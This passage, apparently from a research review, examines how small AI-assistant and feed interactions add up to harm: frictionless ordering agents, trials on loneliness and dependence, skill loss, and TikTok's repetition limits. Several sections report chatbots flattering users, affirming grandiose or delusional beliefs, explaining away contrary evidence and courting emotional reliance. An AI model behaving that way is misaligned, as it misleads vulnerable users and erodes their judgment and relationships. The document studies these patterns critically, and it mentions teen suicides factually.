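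A user who gives later effects their full weight would refuse the meal whether or not the agent made it easier to get, so the convenience doesn't harm them. It does the most harm to people who relied on the effort of getting the meal to stop them, perhaps without knowing it.

Experiments with food support the idea that small amounts of effort affect how much people consume. In a Cochrane review of how the position of products affects consumption, Hollands and colleagues (2019) combined 12 studies with about 1,100 participants and found that people ate moderately less when the food was farther away. The reviewers had low certainty in this result and found no eligible studies of alcohol or tobacco. Reaching for food is also very different from ordering it through an agent, so the review doesn't show how much an agent would change what a household buys.

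Each product has its own natural stopping points. When wine runs out, someone has to decide whether to buy more, but a standing order removes that decision. A betting account that reaches zero forces a pause just when the gambler most wants to win the money back. An agent with permission to top up the account removes that pause, and a gambler chasing losses can lose much more in one night. With online shopping, the pleasure may come mostly from ordering, in which case receiving the parcel does little to reduce the wish to order again.

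But shops and delivery companies had already removed most of this effort before agents arrived. If the user can order wine with two taps, an agent that saves one tap contributes very little, and the pattern may not meet the condition that the assistant's help contributed to the harm. An agent is more likely to matter when it removes the decision as well as the taps, as with automatic reorders and top-ups.

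A weekly order of four bottles of wine may be good help for a couple who have shared that much for years and can no longer carry it home because of bad arthritis. The effort of carrying it only got in the way of something they had already decided to do, and never prompted them to reconsider. Convenience can also help a user resist an impulse. A user who has the agent order groceries every Sunday has food in the house at eleven at night, when a takeaway would otherwise be tempting.

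### Hardening of beliefs

A user who has quarrelled with their sister describes what happened and asks whether they were right to be angry. The assistant says the anger makes sense, and the user feels understood but hasn't heard the sister's side. The next night they tell the story again, a little more firmly, and the assistant can now build on the first version. With each retelling, talking to the sister seems harder compared with talking to the assistant.

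Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, makes this worse. Careful reasoning may not be enough protection. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. This could still happen when the chatbot could not make false claims, or when the user knew it might be sycophantic.

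True statements can mislead when they are a one-sided selection. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that their sister resents them. The assistant recalls five real incidents from earlier chats, each twice as likely to have happened if she resents them than if she doesn't. A user who takes these as a fair sample should become 97% confident that she does (odds of 32 to 1). The assistant has said nothing false, but it has left out the times she was kind, perhaps because the user never mentioned them.

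Users and chatbots can influence each other. *Technological folie à deux (2025)* reports a simulation in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. They discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns, and each side's messages amplified the other's beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion (2026)* found a similar loop in real chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages influenced its own later ones most over time. Memory could carry this influence across conversations, because a stored summary of last week's interpretation becomes part of this week's context.

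*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of severe cases. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and an AI model labeled the messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One, for example, said an idea was the kind that becomes multibillion-dollar intellectual property. The chatbots also sometimes explained away evidence against what the user believed. One participant first used a chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

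Some kinds of message were associated with much longer conversations. After either the user or the AI expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send them.

Moore and colleagues chose only logs that showed signs of delusion, so their figures don't measure how often chatbots lead people into delusions or how much sycophancy an ordinary user receives. They also had no diagnoses or health outcomes. On a checked sample, the labeling model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Most of the conversations they could match to a model were with GPT-4o, now an older model, though the GPT-5 logs also contained sycophancy and delusions.

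In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, users with simulated psychosis or mania drew the most concerning behaviour from the chatbot, and it rose most steeply for them as conversations went on. When the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply in such conversations with a calmer one, later replies were less concerning. The difference was still detectable five exchanges later, although it was small. At least in simulation, then, the chatbot's own replies help to drive the escalation, and one better reply can reduce it.

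The harm may not appear in the text. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) argues that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from others and an increasingly narrow focus on the chatbot, even when no message is overtly unsafe. It compares tests that look only at outputs to an alcohol programme that enrols only people with visible jaundice. Reading whole transcripts would help, but two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence, and how strongly they want to continue. These questions would suit the user with the sister as well as someone with a delusion.

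Repeated validation can also be what a person needs. For example, a manager humiliates an employee in meetings and later denies it, and the employee starts to doubt their own memory. Night after night, the employee asks the assistant whether they are overreacting. The assistant takes the distress seriously and helps the employee keep dated notes of what was said and who was present, including on days when the manager behaved well. Like the user with the sister, the employee grows more certain, but a colleague who was in the meetings can check the notes.

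## What studies of weeks and months of use have found

Researchers have to follow real users over time to find out whether these mechanisms leave people worse off. They have mostly run randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses an assistant or how it behaves. Most of these trials lasted between two and eight weeks. Researchers have also used repeated surveys, chat logs and simulated users.

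### Two weeks without AI

The closest test of cumulative harm from individually harmless requests is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They used a browser extension to block 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The design follows earlier experiments that paid people to leave social media.

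These users mostly wanted practical help, and few of their requests would have worried a reviewer. About 84% said they used AI most often for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. An effect of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also met people in person more often and felt more supported. Their emotional state and general well-being did not measurably change.

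Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI use displaces human contact. An assistant can do this by taking up time, or by answering questions that would otherwise have gone to a person. Someone who asks an assistant rather than a relative for a recipe misses a conversation. In their written answers, participants described asking family members for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues. About 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI, and 19% described seeking more contact in general, but 42% reported little or no change.

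This kind of displacement can happen without craving, avoidance or flattery. It would also be very hard for an assistant to detect, because the harm lies in conversations that never took place and so don't appear in its records.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. This fits the idea that an assistant gradually takes over exchanges that used to involve other people. However, account length was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in age, work or friendships. If the pattern is real, counting minutes would be a poor way to find the users who are losing most.

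Uneven dropout could account for most of the main result. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the quarter of the one-day group who dropped out had ended up 0.3 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, including them would lower that group's average loneliness by about 0.08 and shrink the effect from 0.10 to 0.02. The team reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting only corrects for differences that the surveys recorded.

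People in the 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with less than $6 in the other group, and they knew they were giving something up. Someone who agrees to go two weeks without AI may decide to make good use of the time by seeing friends. The study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out those who relied on it most. At the follow-up, the 14-day group still reported using AI less than the others, so the lasting difference in loneliness may partly reflect a longer break.

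### Three or four weeks with a chatbot

Other trials gave people a chatbot and varied its behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion and showing interest in a bond, and others cold and formal.

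In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and dependence can develop when wanting persists as liking fades. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The team estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

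The rise in sadness is an early warning sign of dependence, but it doesn't establish it. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and people can be sad to lose something they enjoy without being dependent on it.

The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional-topics group did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been directly harmed. This comparison is weaker because the team did not randomly assign people between the single-conversation and month-long studies.

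Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether the model could use a participant's earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory had little effect on most outcomes. It mattered less than the model's behavior, at least over four weeks of short conversations.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because every group used the chatbot, the change of season or another outside event could explain both trends.

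People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the team adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Most participants used it very little, and the average was just over five minutes a day. Among heavier users, non-personal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones, so keeping to practical subjects may offer little protection.

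*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flattery changes how people feel about their relationships. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas twelve times with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or were in a group that used no AI for the study. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. These two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but those who used the sycophantic AI became nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

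The drop in satisfaction seemed to depend on how the AI compared with the people in users' lives. Users in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by those people, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. In the earlier melioration example, evenings with friends became less enjoyable because the user neglected the friendships. This trial suggests that friends can seem less satisfying even when the user sees them just as often.

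The difference was only a fifth of a point, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm. The comparison was with a neutral AI, so the study could not show whether using any AI takes time away from other people. Zhao and colleagues could detect such an effect because one of their groups stopped using AI.

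In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose the assistant's style may therefore do little to protect them.

A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* questions whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right words for people's relationships with chatbots. The trials give this view some support. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models rather than the most intense version, whereas a larger dose of an addictive drug usually increases dependence. Fang and colleagues' participants also scored close to the minimum for problematic use after a week. But a user who isn't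 addicted can still lose contact with friends if chatbot use takes up the time they would have spent together.

### Loss of skills

Researchers can use university courses to measure whether people lose skills when an assistant does work for them. In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at a US university, who taught 2,379 students, to offer an AI tutor or teach as usual (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in sections of the same course without it, and recorded participation in online activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Within the tutor sections, students who used the tutor were more likely than those who didn't to say that they asked their instructors fewer questions.

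These results are weaker evidence that convenient help displaces learning than they appear, because few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. Across all courses, the average loss was 0.29 standard deviations. If students who never opened the tutor were unaffected, those who did would have to have lost nearly two standard deviations on average. That would take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe after one or two sessions. Differences between the instructors, or in how they ran their courses, could explain more of the gap than the tutor does.

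Two larger or longer studies found no such loss. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes, whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Students learned more with these tools. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in a two-year school experiment. Students made gains similar to those from practising on Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, so two years of access involved little use.

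Liu and colleagues cite other experiments in which general-purpose AI improved students' performance on a task but weakened their later performance without it. A household assistant could have a similar effect on someone who stops writing their own difficult emails or phoning the bank. Without the end-of-course exam that can reveal this loss to students, that person may discover it only when the assistant is unavailable.

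Losing a skill is not always a setback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compare it to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They would be concerned only if people lost the skills they need to see their situation accurately, make their own value judgments or act on those judgments. By that standard, forgetting how to format a letter matters less than forgetting how to tell a friend that something is wrong.

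### Small doses that did not add up

Some effects barely accumulate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion by AI did little to change people's political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

If each small push had added even modestly to the last, eight weeks of them should have produced a clear shift. The absence of one is a strong reason not to multiply a small effect by the number of times it occurs. It also weakens the case for treating slow, hidden persuasion as a major danger of long-term use, at least for political opinions.

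This experiment provides little evidence about whether reassurance or avoidance builds up over months. The nightly reassurance in the invented case can build up without changing the user's opinion of anything, because the relief it brings gives the user a reason to ask again. Covert arguments give people no comparable reason to return to a subject.

### Reverse causation

Surveys cost less than trials and can reach many more assistant users. They often find that heavy users are lonelier or more anxious. This could be because the use harms them, or because lonely and anxious people use assistants more (reverse causation).

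A survey can find that heavy users of an assistant are much lonelier than light users even if the assistant has no effect on loneliness. This would happen if lonely people talked to it for an hour a day and everyone else for ten minutes. Heavy users could remain the loneliest group even if the assistant made every user slightly less lonely. A third factor, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, can also produce this pattern, since it may leave someone both lonely and more inclined to talk to an assistant.

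In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found lower well-being among people who used companion chatbots more intensively and disclosed more to them. Disclosure might be harmful, perhaps because it replaces confiding in a friend. But people who are struggling also have more troubles to disclose, so the link could appear even if talking to the chatbot helped them.

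Researchers can learn more from panel studies, which survey the same people several times. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this in *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* If a person's use rises before their loneliness does, the rise in loneliness cannot have caused the rise in use. The study of Chinese adolescents described earlier found the opposite order, with anxiety and depression predicting later dependence on AI.

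Even when chatbot use rises before loneliness does, it may not be the cause. After a break-up in March, someone may turn to a chatbot within days but not feel very lonely until their friends stop checking on them in May, though the break-up caused both changes. Zhao and colleagues give this problem as a reason for running an experiment, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in past break-ups, existing loneliness and everything else.

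A rise in use is still relevant to an assistant when the harm is causing the use, rather than the reverse. If a user asks for more reassurance because their job is making them anxious, the assistant may not be contributing to the harm, but the requests are still a sign that something is wrong.

### What a million conversations can show

Chat logs record what users and assistants wrote, so studies that use them don't have to rely on users' memories. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from one week in December 2025. They used Anthropic's models to classify the conversations, and over 95% of the models' ratings in a validation set were within one severity level of human ratings.

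The team looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead a user to believe something false, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. They compare this to the influence of a doctor over a patient, who depends on the doctor for medicine and for an understanding of the illness. That dependence creates a potential for harm even when the doctor uses the influence well, so a high rating does not mean that harm occurred.

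| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs of severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

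Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it because the words did not sound like their own. The last two figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant. But the 8% figure includes many cases in which the user may have used the advice well.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users' immediate approval is therefore a poor test of whether a conversation served them well. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people giving feedback had changed.

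For cumulative harm, the study's main limitation is that privacy rules confined the analysis to single conversations. It therefore cannot show whether conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are spread evenly across users or concentrated in a small group. If they were spread evenly, someone who has five conversations a day, or about 1,800 a year, would have one or two of these a year. If they are concentrated, a small group of users may have dozens while most have none.

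It would also miss the invented user almost entirely, because each cancellation or reassurance would probably receive a low rating on its own. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated disempowerment compounds, because people who act on distorted beliefs can end up in situations that do not reflect what they value. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether it happens.

### Simulated users

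Simulations can test months of conversation without putting anyone at risk. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework called Theater-Stage-Judge (TSJ). It generates daily events for an invented child, teenager or young adult, uses one language model to play that person, and uses another to score the companion's replies from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). The team tested six models in 432 trials of 30 simulated days each. The companion received memories of earlier days, and each day's events depended on what had happened before, whereas Sterna and colleagues used a fixed script.

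The models scored lowest on encouraging young adults to be independent (an average of 1.92) and on helping them reconnect with other people (2.06). They did better at preventing obvious harm. Some also responded less safely to moderately vulnerable users than to highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because a clear crisis triggers safeguards that more ambiguous signs do not. This is relevant to harm that builds up slowly, which may never involve an obvious crisis.

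TSJ tests models using simulated users. Each simulated user has numerical levels of traits such as loneliness or separation anxiety. After each day, a language model sets how much these levels change, by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the simulated teenager becomes more dependent, that shows how the framework represents dependence, not that a real teenager would respond the same way. The researchers checked the scoring against three human experts on 100 episodes and found substantial agreement. This supports the ratings of the companion's replies, but it does not validate how the simulated user develops.

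Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety. Their main evidence is the share of trials in which the average score so far remained at or above the first day's score. By day 30, that share had fallen to about 47% across the six models. But random variation could produce a similar drop even if the replies never got worse. Suppose a model scores 4 on half of all days and 2 on the other half, in random order. Its average will settle near 3, so the half of trials that began with a 4 will end below their starting score. The share of trials at or above their starting score would begin at 100%, fall quickly and level off near 50%.

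Some of the decline may still be real. Only 37.5% of MiniMax-M2.5's trials stayed at or above their first-day score, and its problems took longer to appear than those of most other models. Comparing the average score of the first five days with that of the last five would better test whether replies got worse.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that simulated lives tend to become less realistic as they go on, and that the language models generating them may not produce kinds of harm absent from their training data. A simulation can therefore show that a companion handles a known problem badly on day 25, but it is less likely to reveal an unfamiliar problem that takes a year to develop.

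### From weeks to a year

The trials differ in what they compared and in how the effects changed over time.

| Trial | Length | Main comparison | Change during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 14 days without AI or one day | The gap in daily social contact widened |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral AI | The shift towards asking AI for advice appeared early and persisted |
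| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | The difference in appeal shrank, but sadness at parting grew |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and different topics | Average daily use stayed about the same |

These results do not establish a single rate of build-up that can be projected over a year. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap of 0.19 points in social satisfaction over three weeks. At the same rate, the gap would reach about 3.3 points after a year, and average satisfaction would fall from 5.7 to 2.4 out of 7. But the gap could also have already levelled off at 0.19, or it could shrink as users tired of the flattery. The researchers say they do not know whether the effects would intensify or plateau.

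A two-week break from AI may not show the full effects of a year of use. A user who has been asking an assistant questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague can go back to the colleague the next day, but repairing friendships with people who stopped inviting them months ago may take longer than two weeks. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues could therefore underestimate long-term harm. It could also overestimate that harm if much of the extra socialising came from the novelty of the break and would have faded by the second month.

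A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people, because it could come from a small effect on everyone or from a large effect on a few and none on most. If four weeks of use badly harmed one person in a thousand, a trial with 2,000 participants would include about two such people, and researchers would struggle to tell those cases apart from crises that would have happened anyway.

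None of these trials tested a household agent that orders goods, cancels plans or answers messages for months. They provide some evidence that practical AI use can reduce human contact, and that flattery can make other people seem less satisfying. They do not show whether an agent that makes wine easier to order leads a household to drink more. A direct test could randomly assign households to an agent that reorders automatically or one that asks before each order, then compare their total purchases from all shops over a year.

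## What recommender systems show about serving the next choice

Nobody has yet run that trial on household agents, but social media companies have spent years serving people whatever they seem likely to choose next. A recommender system is software that decides which videos, posts or products to show someone. It usually predicts how likely that person is to watch, like or comment on each item, and puts whatever scores highest first in the feed. The person's reactions are then used to make the next predictions.

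This method infers what users want from what they choose, so the company never has to ask them. Economists call the assumption that choices show preferences "revealed preference". One reason to doubt it is present bias, since people often choose at night what they would have turned down that morning. Another reason is the feed's own influence. Li and colleagues point to research on media use in which people pick material that suits their interests, and the material then changes those interests. Someone who watches ten videos about break-ups may have gone looking for them, or may have seen the first three by chance in a bad week.

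### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping the host would move the bowl somewhere else. Refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

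Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item in the feed, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if so the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

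A session therefore has two phases. The user's real interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W. The impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self can foresee the average result, and it stays away from the platform if expected welfare is negative. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. With invented values of v = 1.5 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

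| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds real interest longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The platform can observe how many items a user consumes but not the user's welfare. The second and third feeds would look equal in an experiment that compared session length, although one is worth seven times as much to the user. If the platform can only change moreishness, the feed that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. Engagement rises steadily as moreishness increases to that point, beyond which the user deletes the app.

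Making content more moreish isn't always harmful. Suppose every increase of 0.1 in p also makes each item more enjoyable, adding 0.04 to v. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. A platform that maximised session length would keep raising p to about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 19 items and welfare has fallen to zero. Longer sessions therefore go with higher welfare only until p reaches 0.5.

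These problems can arise even when a platform aims only to make its users better off. Kleinberg and colleagues assume such a platform, and it goes wrong because it infers users' welfare from their behaviour. An independent browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed using the same data would make the same mistake. A well-meant household agent could make it too if it treated an increase from one bottle of wine to four as proof that the user enjoys the wine.

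The model assumes that items don't change with time and that past use doesn't alter the user, so it explains evenings that go on too long but not habits that worsen over months. It also assumes that the deliberate self predicts its own behaviour correctly. This leaves out naive users, who expect to watch for ten minutes but stay for an hour, and who could keep coming back to a feed that leaves them worse off every time.

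### Experiments on social media use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure how much social media use comes from self-control problems. About 2,000 Americans installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to cut their social media use for three weeks. They also let a random group set daily time limits on their own apps, without paying them to do so.

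People who could set limits on their own use used social media about 16% less over 12 weeks. People whose choices already matched their plans would have no reason to limit themselves, so this is good evidence that many people's choices did not match their plans. The payments reduced use much more while they lasted, and use stayed lower after they ended. Social media use is therefore partly a habit, in which using it more today leads people to use it more tomorrow.

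The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They got this figure by fitting an economic model to the experiment's results, so it depends partly on the model's assumptions. It is also an average over volunteers who agreed to let an app track them. Even if the estimate is accurate, people with perfect self-control would keep more than two-thirds of their use.

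In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they chose to use Facebook less afterward. Their earlier choice to spend that hour on Facebook was therefore not reliable evidence that it was good for them. But they also knew less about the news during the break, so some of what they had been clicking on was beneficial. The two-week break from AI described earlier reduced loneliness without measurably changing general well-being, so the two products may affect people differently.

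In early 2023, Milli and colleagues asked several hundred Twitter users to compare the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for them with the newest posts from accounts they followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users slightly preferred its selection overall, but did not prefer the political posts it picked.

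When the team re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but the ranking also tended to favour posts from the user's own political side. Asking users what they want corrects some of the errors made by inferring it from their behaviour, although their answers have biases too.

### Limits on repetition

Besides asking users what they want, video platforms limit some sequences of videos that their rules allow individually. Public pressure for such limits grew with the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in 2017. The coroner at her 2022 inquest concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. In the six months before her death, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Some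 of what she saw was graphic enough to fail a check of individual items, so her case is only partly one of cumulative harm.

TikTok (2021) announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos about extreme dieting or fitness, sadness, or break-ups. It described such content as "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, later described limits that also covered sexually suggestive videos.

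YouTube has a similar rule for teenagers. It covers videos that compare physical features and rank some types above others, or that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights. YouTube's advisers had told it that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after seeing repeated messages about ideal standards. According to Google's *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube*, the rule also applied from the start to videos of intimidation and of fights without physical contact. YouTube has since widened the rule.

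These rules are the clearest precedent for treating a pattern of requests as a safety matter. Both companies acknowledge in writing that a series of videos can do harm even when each video passes review. Their response is proportionate, since they leave the videos on the platform and change only the recommendations. YouTube bases its limit on the viewer's age as well as the content, so the same run of fitness videos can be acceptable for a parent but too much for a child.

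### Whether the limits work

TikTok's reports do not show whether its limit helps. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined the risk assessment that TikTok published in 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok spreads similar videos out, a method it calls "dispersion". In the assessment, it does not state how much repetition it tolerates, only that it adjusts its tolerance in light of new information.

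TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it removes. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so that number doesn't measure whether a user still gets a fifth sad video in a row. The company also reports how many people use its controls, but not what happens to their feeds afterwards. A developer of assistants would make the same mistake if it judged a safeguard against harmful patterns by the number of dangerous requests it refused.

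TikTok did run an experiment that could have measured the effect. When it introduced a safeguard against repetition in 2021, it kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year, according to a sealed company document that Bloomberg obtained (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*). The company wanted to know whether the safer feed would reduce engagement. It could have compared the two groups' sleep or mood to see whether the safeguard protected anyone.

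The group without the safeguard included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. Almost 10% broke its rules. Another 73% were within the rules but had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles, so enforcing the rules perfectly on each video would still have left most of what he saw in place. We cannot tell from his record whether dispersion would have changed what happened to him. Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* that two US senators have since demanded answers about the experiment. TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues to invest significantly in safety.

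New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok also tested a fake version of a user control. The state says thousands of people, including children, turned on Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting their recommendations, and some got a version that did nothing. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports the state's claim that TikTok compared the groups on time spent and advertising revenue. TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

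Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes manual and automated tests of the feed in France, using invented accounts registered as teenagers. Accounts that showed an interest in sadness or mental-health struggles soon received depressive videos. The tests show that the limits can fail, but they can't measure the harm to real teenagers because the accounts were invented. They also can't show how much worse the feed would have been without any limits.

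### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has made repetition itself a legal issue. It opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a summary of the case by the law firm Schjødt. In 2026 the Commission published three sets of preliminary findings.

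The first set, in February, concerned features that keep people scrolling, such as autoplay, push notifications and infinite scroll. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission faulted the company for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested real breaks, including at night, and phasing out infinite scroll. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

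The European Commission issued findings on minors' accounts in July and addressed what it calls the "rabbit hole effect" on 6 November. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which the Commission says can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data.

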